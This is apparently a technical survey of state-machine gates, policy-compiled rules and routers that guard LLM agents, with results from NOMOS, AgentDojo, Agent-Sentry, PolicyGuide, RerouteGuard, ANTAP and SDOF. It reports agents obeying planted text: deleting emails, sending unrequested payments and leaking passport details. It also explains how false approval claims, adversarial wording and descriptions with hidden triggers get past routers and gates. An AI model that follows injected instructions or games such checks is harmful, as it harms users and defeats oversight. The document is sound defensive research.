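NOMOS replays its rules over recorded sessions of an ungated agent to catch rules that run but do the wrong thing. In a test on a telecoms policy, one clause required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are proper. The rule passed every static check, but in the replay it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in sessions the agent had completed successfully.

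Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with gemma-4-26B as the agent. The gate reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the hand-written rules from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance, but the rates at which it succeeded on all of two, three or four attempts rose significantly. The retail success rate did not change significantly.

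The 40 remaining retail violations show typical compilation errors. Twenty-one broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. Another 14 broke the confirmation clause, mostly because the compiled rule left out the tool for changing a customer's address. The compiler had produced candidate rules from only 8 of the retail policy's 12 sections. The gate does not report when the compiler has dropped a clause.

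### NOMOS under attack

Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Its agents carry out ordinary tasks in four settings, with text planted in their tools' results to divert them. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a page of policy for each setting. They already knew the attacks, and they revised the banking policy once after it interfered with ordinary tasks. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how a policy would perform if its writers didn't know the attacks.

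| Setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, files, calendar) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The central banking rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. The agent still followed the planted text in 122 of the 288 attack runs, issuing a call that contained the attacker's account number or password, but the gate blocked every such call. The result was the same when the planted text also included a claim that the account holder had approved the payment.

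The gate made the Slack agent nearly useless. A typical task is to summarise an article a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team, so the agent has to act on links and names it finds by reading. The rule that blocks injected targets also blocks legitimate ones found in the same way.

In an earlier set of Slack rules, the compiler had attached a condition on the argument `recipient` to tools that have no such argument, so the condition never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. A further check replaced it with a broader condition. This stopped all 15 attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

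Some harmful actions ran despite the gate, and AgentDojo did not count all of them because it scores attacks by whether they achieve the attacker's goal. Several ran because a compiled rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. In the travel setting, an injected instruction made the agent create a calendar event for a hotel booking. The clause required the user to have asked for an event with that title and those participants. The rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so the user's request for an email satisfied it. In another compilation of the same policy, the same model produced a rule that would have blocked the event.

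The rule on deleting emails had the same weakness. Its clause depended on whether the assistant had sent the email, but the rule again checked only for a request to change something. Injected instructions led Llama-3.3-70B, acting as the agent, to delete 37 of the user's emails across eight of the 560 workspace runs. In two runs it also deleted files numbered 1 and 2, because the request contained a numbered list and the gate treated those numbers as named by the user.

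In other cases, the policy itself allowed the harm. In one, a travel user had asked the Llama agent to email an address, and an injection made it send the user's passport and credit-card numbers there. The policy allowed sending such details to any address the user had named, so this email would have gone through even if the policy had been compiled perfectly.

The banking agents also made payments that nobody had requested, to people already in the transaction history. This happened in 8 of 288 runs with gemma and 11 of 140 with Llama. The Llama payments totalled $41,250, including $40,000 sent in four instalments during a task where the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues point out that the policy permits payments to known recipients. However, it also prohibits changes that the account holder never asked for, and the gate's test for this treats any payment to a known recipient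 as requested. A stricter test that matches each payment to a request could close the gap, but they have not evaluated one.

Four of the five successful travel attacks involved no tool call. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend a place, and the agent did so in its reply, which a gate on tool calls does not check.

### Learning from past sessions

A company without a usable policy may still have records of what its agents have done. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a finite-state machine from such records as follows:

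1. They replace each message in a trace with a symbol, such as the name of the tool it calls.
2. They arrange all the sequences in a prefix tree, in which two sequences share a path until they first differ.
3. They merge all points in the tree that the same symbol leads to. In the sequence search, edit, search, execute, the two searches become one state, and the path between them becomes a loop.
4. They remove transitions that occurred only once, unless a state would have no other way forward.

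The machine has one state for each symbol in the alphabet 𝒜, plus a start state:

|Q| = |𝒜| + 1

Across twelve public datasets, this produced machines with 7 to 43 states. They could follow an average of at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out traces.

The method uses records of what agents did, but no examples of sequences that should be impossible. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough, in general, to identify the language they come from, meaning the full set of valid sequences. Cho and colleagues therefore record only which activity has directly followed which. Their examples include failed runs as well as successful ones, so the machine describes what agents tend to do rather than what they are allowed to do.

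This difference matters if a developer uses the machine as a gate. Suppose the shop's records contain some "staff override" refunds, in which `issue_refund` comes directly after `verify_identity`. If the traces list only tool calls, the learned machine will merge the employees' sessions with everyone else's and allow every customer a refund straight after the identity check.

The researchers' tests show a similar weakness. Their machines rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled steps, but only between 61% and 98%, depending on the dataset, of real traces with one step missing, as it would be if an agent skipped an eligibility check.

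Cho and colleagues mainly use the machines to predict failure. Whether a trace fitted the machine did not predict whether the task succeeded. They got better predictions by combining measures of how unusual each step was with details such as the error rate in each state. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Their classifier reached 0.941 on telecoms customer service, 0.894 on a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, and 0.799 on a coding agent.

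Those figures use complete traces. A simple monitor for the coding agent raised its alarm after 32% of a run on average and caught 95.5% of the failures. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so raising the alarm on every run would have given a slightly better F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms (0.914 against 0.904). About a quarter of the way through a run, the AUROC was 0.66. A monitor with that score may help a developer decide which runs to inspect, but it is a poor basis for blocking a payment.

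*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) compiles an automaton from verified harmless sessions alone, while *AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) also learns from attacks. For each action, Agent-Sentry records which tools the agent had already used to gather information, and whether the action's arguments came from the user's request or from tool results. It sorts these patterns into three graphs: a benign graph for patterns from harmless sessions, an adversarial graph for patterns from attacks, and an ambiguous graph for patterns that occur in both.

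Agent-Sentry allows actions that match the benign graph and blocks those that match the adversarial one. If a pattern is ambiguous or new, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request. The model receives the request and the tool calls but not the documents the agent has read, so text planted in those documents cannot influence it directly.

Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 1,455 harmless traces and 5,278 attacks, and varied how many of them it could learn from:

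| Share of traces used for learning | Harmless traces allowed | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.6% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 94.6% | 9.5% |

The test always used the full collection, so in the last row Agent-Sentry's graphs had already been built from every test trace. Even so, more attacks got through than with half the data. As more harmless traces were added, some patterns that had previously appeared only in attacks also appeared in ordinary use. These patterns moved to the ambiguous graph, and the judge let some of the attacks pass. With all the data, 70.1% of the Slack traces and 61.6% of the banking traces went to the judge. The judge alone let 19.0% of attacks through, so the graphs helped. In live runs on AgentDojo, Agent-Sentry reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 3.7% and hardly affected ordinary tasks.

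Rules learned from traces tend to reflect what is usual rather than what is permitted, so a legitimate but rare request may look suspicious and an attack that follows a common pattern may pass. Sequeira and colleagues call such attacks mimicry and suggest adding information that traces lack, such as the user's role or a spending limit.

### Generating a machine for one task

A machine for a whole shop has to allow everything that any customer might legitimately need. A machine for a single request can be much stricter. dystopiabreaker.xyz's *Mitigating prompt injection with model-defined finite automata over agent trajectories* (2026), a blog post from February, proposes generating one each time. A planner, which is a separate language model, reads only the trusted description of the task and writes down the permitted sequences of tool calls. For a request to find the participants of one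 meeting and schedule a follow-up, it writes:

`(search_calendar_events | get_day_calendar_events)+ create_calendar_event`

The vertical bar means "or", and the plus sign means "one or more times". The agent may therefore search the calendar either way as often as it needs to, and then create one event. A compiler turns the expression into a finite-state machine. If a planted instruction leads the agent to call an email tool, the machine rejects the call and reminds the agent of its task.

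The planner writes the expression before the agent has read anything, so planted text cannot influence the first version. But the planner may have misjudged what the task requires, so the agent can ask it to revise the expression. The planner then reviews the agent's transcript and may amend the expression. That transcript can contain planted text, so an attacker could influence the revision. A more cautious design would show the planner only the names of the tools called so far, or ask the user to approve any extension to the expression.

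Progent, another system, can have a language model write rules about tools and their arguments for each request. Yu and colleagues tested this version on the AgentDojo banking tasks. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks exploited two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and the other to pay the bill in a certain file. Neither request contained an account number, so the generated rules could not specify the recipient and allowed payment to the attacker's account.

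A model that writes rules in advance has to predict what the agent will discover only during the task. Rules that are too narrow block legitimate work, while overly broad ones can let attacks through. In the same tasks, NOMOS blocked payments to the attacker's account because its rule came from the bank's policy rather than the request. It also blocked the legitimate payment for the bill, whose account number appeared only in the file.

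### Checking against the wrong specification

Wherever the states and rules come from, a developer can test whether the software follows them exactly. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a system that automates research and tracks which claims depend on which evidence. A claim can be unsupported, supported, verified, contested or stale, and four other kinds of record have their own states. The researchers tried every ordered pair of states within each kind of record, 107 in all, and the moves the software allowed matched the documented tables of allowed moves in every case.

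They also ran random sequences of legitimate operations, and the first run exposed a mistake in the design. The original tables did not let a stale claim leave that state or a supported claim become unsupported. Ordinary operations, such as adding a new requirement that the evidence did not yet meet, caused these changes, so software that followed the tables perfectly would have been wrong. The researchers corrected the specification, and the final version handled 4,611 random operations without rejecting a legitimate one.

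Kumar and colleagues conclude that the test shows agreement with their own tables, "not that they are the right tables for any workflow". In another experiment, they deleted 5% of the recorded links between claims and evidence. When they then withdrew evidence, 17.2% of the statements that should have lost their approval kept it. The system cannot report such an error because it checks only the links it has on record.

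The refund machine would pass an exhaustive test of this kind despite its "staff override" shortcut, because the shortcut is part of the diagram.

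## How does a request end up in the wrong state?

The shop's policy rules out a refund for the £900 laptop, but the buyer falsely tells the support agent that a member of staff has already approved one. The router labels the message "staff override", and the session runs as follows.

| Step | State before | What happens | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | agent calls `verify_identity` | details match | identified |
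| 2 | identified | router reads the request | label "staff override" | refund open |
| 3 | refund open | agent calls `issue_refund` for £900 | guard passes, payment made | closed |

The override skips the eligibility check, so it has to save the order's details itself. Otherwise the guard would block every refund that employees approve by hand. Here it saves the details of the laptop order, and the agent requests a refund of the correct price to the card the customer used. The shop loses £900, although an audit of the tool calls against the machine's rules would find nothing wrong.

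The machine's rule and the shop's policy depend on different facts. For an order o, they are:

policy: pay if eligible(o) or approved(o)

machine: pay if eligible(o) or label = "staff override"

For an order that isn't eligible, the two agree only if the router assigns the label exactly when an authorised employee has approved the refund. But the employee may have approved it yesterday in another system, and the router has only a sentence about the approval.

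### Two requests that look the same

The gate bases its decision on the label and on any other evidence it holds, such as the result of the identity check and the order data. Let x be the text of a request, r(x) the router's label, e the other evidence and g the gate's decision. Then for any two requests:

if r(x₁) = r(x₂) and e₁ = e₂, then g(r(x₁), e₁) = g(r(x₂), e₂)

The proof is that a function gives the same output for the same inputs. Suppose x₁ comes from an employee entering an approved refund, x₂ comes from the buyer of the laptop, and both give the gate the same label and evidence. The gate must either allow both refunds, which is a miss, or block both, which is a false block. Adding states or guards doesn't help if they depend on the same label and evidence, because both sessions will pass through them in the same way.

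A better router might give the two texts different labels if they differ, but no router that reads only the text can reliably tell identical texts apart. For example, an employee might type "Refund approved by the store manager, please pay" into the chat window, and a customer can type the same words. Even a more capable language model could not reliably tell which of them wrote the message, and neither could a person who saw only the chat. The gate needs evidence from outside the chat about who is writing, such as a staff login.

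### Five causes of misrouting

Many misrouted requests are made in good faith. A customer may write that "the man in your Leeds shop said I'd get my money back". Even if this is true, it is unclear whether the man approved a refund or just explained the policy. The router has to choose between "refund" and "staff override", and the customer doesn't know about this choice.

Other requests fall outside what the machine covers. The shop's router has three labels, and none fits an employee's question about her staff discount. If the router must pick one, the mention of staff may make "staff override" the closest match. Adding a "none of these" label helps, but the router may still pick one of the other three.

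A message can also contain two requests, such as a question about where a laptop is and a request for a refund on a kettle. If the router assigns one label to the whole message, "order question" blocks the legitimate refund request, while "refund" opens the eligibility check for both orders. The wider permission does little harm here because the check still compares each order with the policy. It would matter more if an employee entered an approved refund for one order and asked about another in the same message.

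In adversarial routing, someone chooses a request's wording to get a more permissive label. The buyer of the laptop did this by lying, but an attacker can also use text that means little to a human reader and still changes the classifier's output.

The misleading text may also come from a third party. If the shop's router reads the notes on an order along with the customer's message, whoever wrote the notes can influence the label, even if the customer is honest and never sees the planted text.

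### Designs in which text chooses the state

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about Swiss companies using a database built from seven million official records. The language model GPT-4o mini first assigns each question one of five labels: identifying a company or person, exploring its connections, retrieving its history, calculating statistics, or unrestricted exploration. The label determines which tools the agent receives. For a statistical question, the agent gets only tools that calculate totals and rankings, so it can't page through hundreds of records. A separate five-state machine guides the follow-up, for example by suggesting a company's history once the user has seen its connections.

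The router made the agent more reliable. On 300 questions, 7.3% of runs with the router showed signs of failure, such as errors or empty results, compared with 28.0% without it. Average answer quality on those questions did not differ significantly. On 60 further questions with hand-checked answers, the mean correctness score was 0.83 with the router and 0.71 without it. All these questions were benign, so the results don't show how the router would handle a user trying to mislead it. The agent's tools are for looking up information, so a wrong label usually leads to a poor answer rather than a financial loss.

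The same system can also set a state without interpreting text. If the user clicks on a company in the dashboard, the software passes its identifier to the agent, and the state machine skips the step of working out which company the user means.

**Choosing the nearest state.** *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from China Mobile that directs requests to language models or specialised agents. Its state machine has states such as "travel-related", "finance-related" and "generic query", and the current state determines which agents are available. Combined states such as "travel and food" cover requests with two intents.

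The system first applies keyword rules. If these are inconclusive, it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Developers write a description of each state, and the system chooses the state whose description is closest to the user's message:

state = argmax over s of cos(v(message), v(description of s))

Here v(·) is the embedding of a text, and the cosine is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

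The formula always returns a state, even if every description is a poor match. It also measures similarity of meaning, which is a poor guide to whether a request is authorized. In the shop, a claim that a manager has approved a refund would be close to a description of "staff override" whether or not the claim was true. The keyword rules can also choose the wrong state. One example rule assigns the file-upload state to any message that contains a slash, which would include a question about 24/7 support.

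Neither the keyword rules nor the embedding formula uses the current state, so a single message could move the machine from any state to any other. In the refund machine, by contrast, the override works only from *identified*, so a customer must first pass the identity check. The system that Guo and colleagues describe also caches routes and reuses them for repeated or very similar requests, so it could repeat a wrong one. Their experiments tested only the choice between language models, so the state machine's error rate is unknown.

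**Tracking progress through a workflow.** Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, use a language model to judge how far each request has progressed. Their system first compiles a company's policy into a graph of steps, with between 104 and 158 nodes for the three policies they tested. At each user message, a second model, called the verifier, does the following:

1. It lists the customer's open requests and matches them with those already on record, so a message with two requests gets two positions in the graph.
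2. For each request, it starts at the recorded position and checks whether the conversation and tool results satisfy the condition of that step.
3. It moves forward until it reaches a step whose condition isn't met, and tells the agent what to do next.

Ordinary code stores the positions between messages. The customer's word is enough to establish their own choices and consent, but a tool result must confirm any facts about eligibility. Under this rule, the laptop buyer's claim of staff approval would not be enough.

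Kang and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. They gave the agent four attempts at each task and measured the share of tasks in which all four succeeded. With cooperative users, the average share across the three policies rose from 0.42 without the verifier to 0.62 with it. Most of the gain came from telecoms, where the share rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The telecoms policy prescribes long sequences of diagnosis and repair. The gain in retail was not statistically significant.

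On a set of 40 telecoms tasks, the full system scored 0.675. With the graph in its own prompt but no verifier, the agent scored 0.325, barely more than the 0.25 it scored with no help. With a verifier that had the policy text but no graph, it scored 0.35. The gain therefore depended on combining the graph with a separate record of progress.

The verifier also makes routing errors. Of 160 telecoms runs, 18 failed, and in 10 of these the verifier sent the customer to a human although the policy allowed a repair.

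The researchers also simulated users who made false claims to get forbidden changes to airline bookings. Each system faced 20 such tasks four times, for a total of 80 runs. The attacks succeeded in 16 runs (20%) with an unguarded agent, ten (12.5%) with PolicyGuard and seven (8.7%) with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard is an earlier system that checks only calls that change data. The two safeguards differed by only three runs, which could easily be chance. On ordinary airline tasks where the agent should refuse a change, PolicyGuard did slightly better than PolicyGuide.

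PolicyGuide's gate is also weaker than the refund machine's. It removes the first unauthorised call that would change data and requests new guidance from the verifier, but then lets further such calls through until the next user message. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat blocked calls immediately, every repeat went through. Kang and colleagues describe the gate as advisory and the verifier's judgments as probabilistic, and advise against using the system as the only control for high-stakes actions.

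### Average accuracy and chosen inputs

Developers usually measure a router's accuracy on a sample of typical requests. If the shop's router labels 9,990 of 10,000 past messages correctly, its accuracy is 99.9%. This gives a useful estimate that about one in 1,000 ordinary messages will be misrouted, because future customers will probably write similarly.

An attacker chooses messages deliberately. If one of the ten errors turned a customer's message into a staff override, an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time and share it with others. The average weights each message by how often customers send it, so a wording that almost nobody uses hardly affects the score. Even a perfect score would show only that the sample contained no such wording. Finding one may take many attempts, but a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker unless the shop limits attempts.

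Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) named this problem control plane integrity in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. The control plane is the part of a system that decides how to use one or more language models, and it has integrity if hostile inputs cannot subvert its decisions. They note that developers can calibrate routers for an expected workload even though the requests may come from adversaries. They also treat the router's robustness as a separate problem from that of the models behind it. Upgrading the shop's agent to a model that resists manipulation would therefore not fix the router.

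### Attacks on routers that choose a model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, measured how easily added text could make four routers misroute requests. These routers estimate a request's difficulty and send it to either a strong, expensive language model or a weak, cheap one. Like the shop's router, they use a classifier whose input an attacker can write. But they do not choose workflow states or grant permissions, so the results are only indirect evidence about a router like the shop's.

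Each router was set to send half of the normal requests to the strong model, GPT-4o, and half to the weak model, Mixtral-8x7B. The attacks had three goals: sending easy requests to the strong model to raise costs, sending hard requests to the weak model to lower quality, and sending harmful requests to the weak model because it refused fewer of them. An attack succeeded if the added text changed the router's choice of model. The first two rows below are for school mathematics problems, and the third is for harmful requests. Each range covers the four routers.

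| Goal | Attacker can see the router's scores | Attacker has no access to the router |
|---|---|---|
| Raise costs | 85.8–99.2% | 41.0–90.4% |
| Lower quality | 10.4–94.8% | 17.8–77.4% |
| Avoid refusals | 8.7–92.4% | 10.2–62.6% |

The last column probably overstates what an outsider could do, because the researchers prepared these attacks by selecting example requests with the help of the same four routers they later tested.

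Pushing requests towards the strong model was generally easier than pushing them towards the weak one, and text meant to do the latter sometimes had the opposite effect. In one router's internal representations, easy requests with the added text were closer to normal hard requests than to normal easy ones. A router could therefore resist most changes of label and still be weak on "staff override", so the shop should measure how often customers' messages get that label.

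For the most vulnerable router, misrouting also raised the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer from 42.8% to 73.4%.

Attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time when the four routers voted, because the same text misled most of them. A filter for unnatural text missed all the attacks written in readable language. Meta's Prompt Guard, a general-purpose filter for attacks on language models, caught most of them but also flagged nearly all normal requests.

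As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose a small classifier that screens each request before it reaches the router. They trained it on pairs of requests to recognise whether both were of the same kind, normal or altered. It compares each new request with four normal ones and blocks the request if most comparisons indicate an attack. It detected nearly all the known attacks and took about nine milliseconds per request. The researchers report a false alarm rate below 2.5% in one part of the paper and below 4% in another.

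They then tested attackers who adapted to the defence. Attackers who could see only the router's and filter's scores never succeeded, but those with full knowledge of both still succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases. Such a filter also has little to detect in a plain lie. The laptop buyer's message is an ordinary sentence that an employee could have written, so the indistinguishability argument applies to the filter as well as the router.

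### Attacks on routers that choose an agent

Planted text can mislead a router even if the user's request is harmless. In *Linguistic Firewall*, Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a router chooses among several agents by reading descriptions that the agents' developers supply. A malicious developer can put instructions to the router in a description.

The researchers set up four honest agents and a malicious one that failed at every task, so the router had no good reason to choose it. They put misleading text in its description and compared three routers. One was a language model that read the descriptions, and another used learned embeddings. The third was their own design, ANTAP, which ignores descriptions. On questions from two general benchmarks, the malicious agent received the following share of requests:

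| Router | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading descriptions | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| Learned embeddings | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| ANTAP | 0.2% | 0.4% |

ANTAP relies on how agents have actually performed. Before an agent joins the system, it answers 1,000 test questions and receives +1 for each correct answer without unauthorised tool calls and −1 otherwise. A regression then finds a list of weights wᵢ for agent i that predicts these marks from the embeddings of the questions. For a new request with embedding z, ANTAP chooses the agent with the highest score:

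chosen agent = argmax over i of wᵢ · z

This formula does not use the descriptions, so changing them cannot change the router's choice. The indistinguishability argument helps the defender here, because the router cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in the planted text and so treats them the same. The guarantee depends on trustworthy test questions and an accurate record of the results.

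ANTAP also did well against agents with hidden triggers, which behave normally until a request contains the trigger. It sent at most 2.4% of triggering requests to the malicious agent, compared with more than 73% for the router that reads descriptions. However, half of the 1,000 test questions contained the triggers, so ANTAP had already learned from the bad behaviour. An agent whose trigger never appeared in testing could still have scored well.

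An attacker could still try to mislead the router through the wording of a request. In another experiment, all the agents were honest but the requests were harmful, and the router was supposed to find an agent that would refuse. ANTAP sent 54.6% of the unaltered requests to an agent that complied. When an attacker with full knowledge of the router altered the wording, ANTAP's share was between 55% and 63%, while the share for the router with learned embeddings rose from 64.2% to over 86%. Alsheich and colleagues elsewhere give ANTAP's figure for unaltered requests as 64.8%, so the exact effect of the altered wording is uncertain, but on either figure ANTAP sent more than half of the unaltered requests to an agent that complied.

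The shop could apply the same principle by keeping order notes and other third-party text away from its router. It cannot withhold the customer's message, because the router needs it to identify what the customer wants.

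## What happened when a state-machine system was tested on adversarial requests?

*SDOF* (May 2026) presents a state machine that decides which operations a group of AI agents may carry out. In a recruitment test, the system blocked all 22 illegal operations that its developers injected. In a separate test, the system's trained router beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by a wide margin. These results don't show that the whole system resists misleading requests, because the system mostly recognised requests by matching strings in the recruitment test, so the router contributed little to that result.

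### Stages, intents and skills

SDOF calls its states stages and defines the machine as a tuple of six parts:

(S, s₀, T, δ, I, Λ)

S is the set of stages, s₀ is the first stage and δ is the transition function, as in any finite-state machine. T is the set of legal transitions between stages. I is the set of intents, the kinds of request the system recognises. Λ binds each intent to the stages in which the system may act on it.

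T and Λ impose different conditions:

the machine may move from stage s to stage s′ only if (s, s′) is in T

the system may act on intent i in stage s only if Λ binds i to s

In the refund machine, T would contain the move from *identified* to *refund open*. Looking up an order doesn't change the machine's stage, so T would not help decide whether the agent may do it. Λ instead lists the stages in which the shop accepts an order question. A developer has to keep the two lists consistent, since Λ could permit an action in a stage where T does not allow the resulting move.

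Requests lead to skills, which are functions that do the work, much like the tools in the refund assistant. Each skill can have preconditions, which serve as guards.

Preconditions are most useful when they depend on records rather than on how the router classifies a message. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) describes a skill selector that uses such preconditions to remove any skill that would fail in the current account or site state. This guarantee holds only if the data is fresh and the selector checks the same conditions as the skill, but it doesn't require an accurate classifier.

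### The order of the checks

The text of *SDOF* claims that the system checks an operation before carrying it out. The printed dispatch algorithm follows that order for two of the three checks:

1. Identify the intent of the message.
2. Check that Λ allows this intent in the current stage.
3. Check the preconditions of the skill.
4. Run the skill.
5. Check that T allows the resulting transition.
6. Move to the new stage.

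The dispatcher checks the transition only after the skill has run, which is too late to prevent a wrong action. Suppose the shop's developer has mistakenly allowed `issue_refund` in *identified*, while T correctly contains no move from *identified* to *closed*. If the dispatcher checked first, it would reject the transition and make no payment. In the printed order, the payment goes out, the dispatcher rejects the transition, and the machine stays in *identified*. `issue_refund` is still allowed there, so the agent could pay the customer again.

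The dispatcher can easily check that the next stage is legal before running a skill if that skill can lead to only one stage. Some skills have several possible results, as when an eligibility check succeeds or fails, so the dispatcher can't know the next stage in advance. It could still require every possible next stage to be legal before running the skill.

The printed algorithm may simplify the software that the researchers ran. The recruitment results don't show whether it does, because the stage check blocked 16 of the 22 injected operations and preconditions blocked the other six, so the transition check blocked none.

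### The recruitment test

The researchers ran 185 recruitment scenarios containing 882 messages. The system completed 86.5% of the scenarios. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report with Wilson's method, which works well for small samples and for percentages near 0% or 100%.

| Measure | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 160 of 185 | 86.5% | 81–91% |
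| Injected illegal operations blocked | 22 of 22 | 100% | 85–100% |
| Operations blocked among those that should have been | 22 of 25 | 88% | 70–96% |

Even a perfect score on 22 cases leaves room for a fairly high error rate. A gate that let through one illegal operation in eight would still block all 22 in about one test out of twenty. The intervals also assume that the cases are a random sample, which an attacker's requests are not.

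The last row gives the system's recall, the share of operations it should have blocked that it did block. Recall is below 100% because the system let three of these operations through. Each used a skill that the machine allows in every stage, but for a purpose that belonged to a particular stage.

For example, a recruitment system might allow a general messaging skill at every stage, since candidates need updates throughout. If someone used it to send a job offer before the interviews, the stage check would let the message through because the skill is allowed at that stage. The shell in a coding agent has the same fault, because one name covers many actions. The developer could separate "send an update" from "send an offer", but if both are free text, some component has to read the message and decide which one it is.

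The researchers also removed the stage check to measure its effect, and the violation rate rose from 2.5% to 19.8%. This is strong evidence that the check matters in this workflow. When only preconditions were checked, many operations evidently had the data they needed but came at the wrong time.

The lower rate, 2.5%, is harder to interpret because it may count attempted violations rather than completed ones. If it is a share of the 882 messages, it equals 22 messages, which is also the number of injected operations, and the system blocked all of those. The three operations that got through would be only about 0.3% of the messages.

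On the same assumption, 19.8% is about 175 messages, seven times the number of illegal operations in the recall figure, so most of these violations would have come from ordinary messages. A scenario that skips a stage may continue out of order, so that one early mistake produces several violations. The increase is therefore better evidence that the stage check keeps a workflow in order than that it stops attackers.

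### The test in eight domains

A second test checked whether the approach works outside recruitment, using 960 dialogues in eight domains from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (2019) introduced the dataset for research on assistants that handle many services.

The dialogues contain no real attackers. Google Research's *Introducing the Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset for Conversational Assistants* describes how a program simulated the outline of each conversation and crowd workers then rephrased it in natural language. The speakers want to find a restaurant or book a ticket, and none tries to get past a gate.

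*SDOF* nevertheless reports 41 "latent violations" in these dialogues. Its developers had mapped the services onto stages in which a search comes first, so a booking without an earlier search can count as a violation. Google's documentation for the dataset instead lists, for each intent, the details that a user must supply before the system makes the call. It also distinguishes transactions, such as bookings and purchases, from searches.

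Someone who already knows the restaurant, the date and the number of guests can supply them without searching. A machine that requires a search would block a booking that the service accepts. Some or all of the 41 cases may therefore violate only SDOF's own ordering, and a developer would have to check each one before counting it as a caught error.

The test shows that the developers could express other kinds of service as stages and intents, but it does not measure how the system responds when a user words a request to mislead it.

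### The router test

SDOF's router is a language model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. They used a family of methods that includes GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, all of which generate several answers to each prompt and compare their scores.

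These methods limit how far each update can change the model. They do so with the ratio ρₜ, the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. As *HISPO* (2026) explains, GRPO and DAPO weight each token by its own ratio, while GSPO gives every token in an answer of n tokens the same weight:

s = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the ratios. It makes training more stable when answers are long, because a few tokens with extreme ratios have less influence. If a router writes only a short label, the choice between these methods probably matters less than the examples it trains on and how the developers score them.

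The researchers measured the trained router's joint accuracy on 47 examples. Joint accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every part is correct. If a model got each part of a two-part answer right 90% of the time, independently of the other, its joint accuracy would be 81%.

| Model | Correct | Joint accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B router | 38 of 47 | 80.9% | 67–90% |
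| GPT-4o | 23 of 47 | 48.9% | 35–63% |

The intervals are wide, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose both models answered the same 47 examples and GPT-4o was right on all nine that the router got wrong, which is the least favourable case for the router. Then only the router would have been right on 24 examples, and only GPT-4o on nine. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur a little over 1% of the time.

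The result supports training a small model for a specific routing task, but it is much weaker evidence of how the router compares with current general models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, three months before *SDOF* appeared. Developers can still use the 2024 versions through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI will shut them down there on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. Comparing the router with a model of that generation could give a very different margin.

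The required format may also have hurt GPT-4o's performance. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested the model on difficult mathematics problems. It solved 56% when it could reason in ordinary text and 40% when the prompt required an answer in JSON, a common format for structured data. With the provider's own JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, it solved 51%. Routing is a different task, so these figures can't be used to correct the 48.9%, but they suggest that a fair comparison should let the general model reason freely before converting its answer into the required format.

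The router's nine errors matter more for the gate's safety than its lead over GPT-4o. It gave a wrong or incomplete answer about one time in five on this test. Joint accuracy counts all errors the same, whether they open a forbidden operation, block a legitimate request, or get a minor detail wrong. A developer would need to know how many of the nine errors led to a more permissive outcome.

### The result with reasoning switched on

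*SDOF* also reports that accuracy collapsed when the model used reasoning mode, writing out its thinking before answering. This is surprising, because a model that thinks first should be more likely to notice that a request is not what it appears to be.

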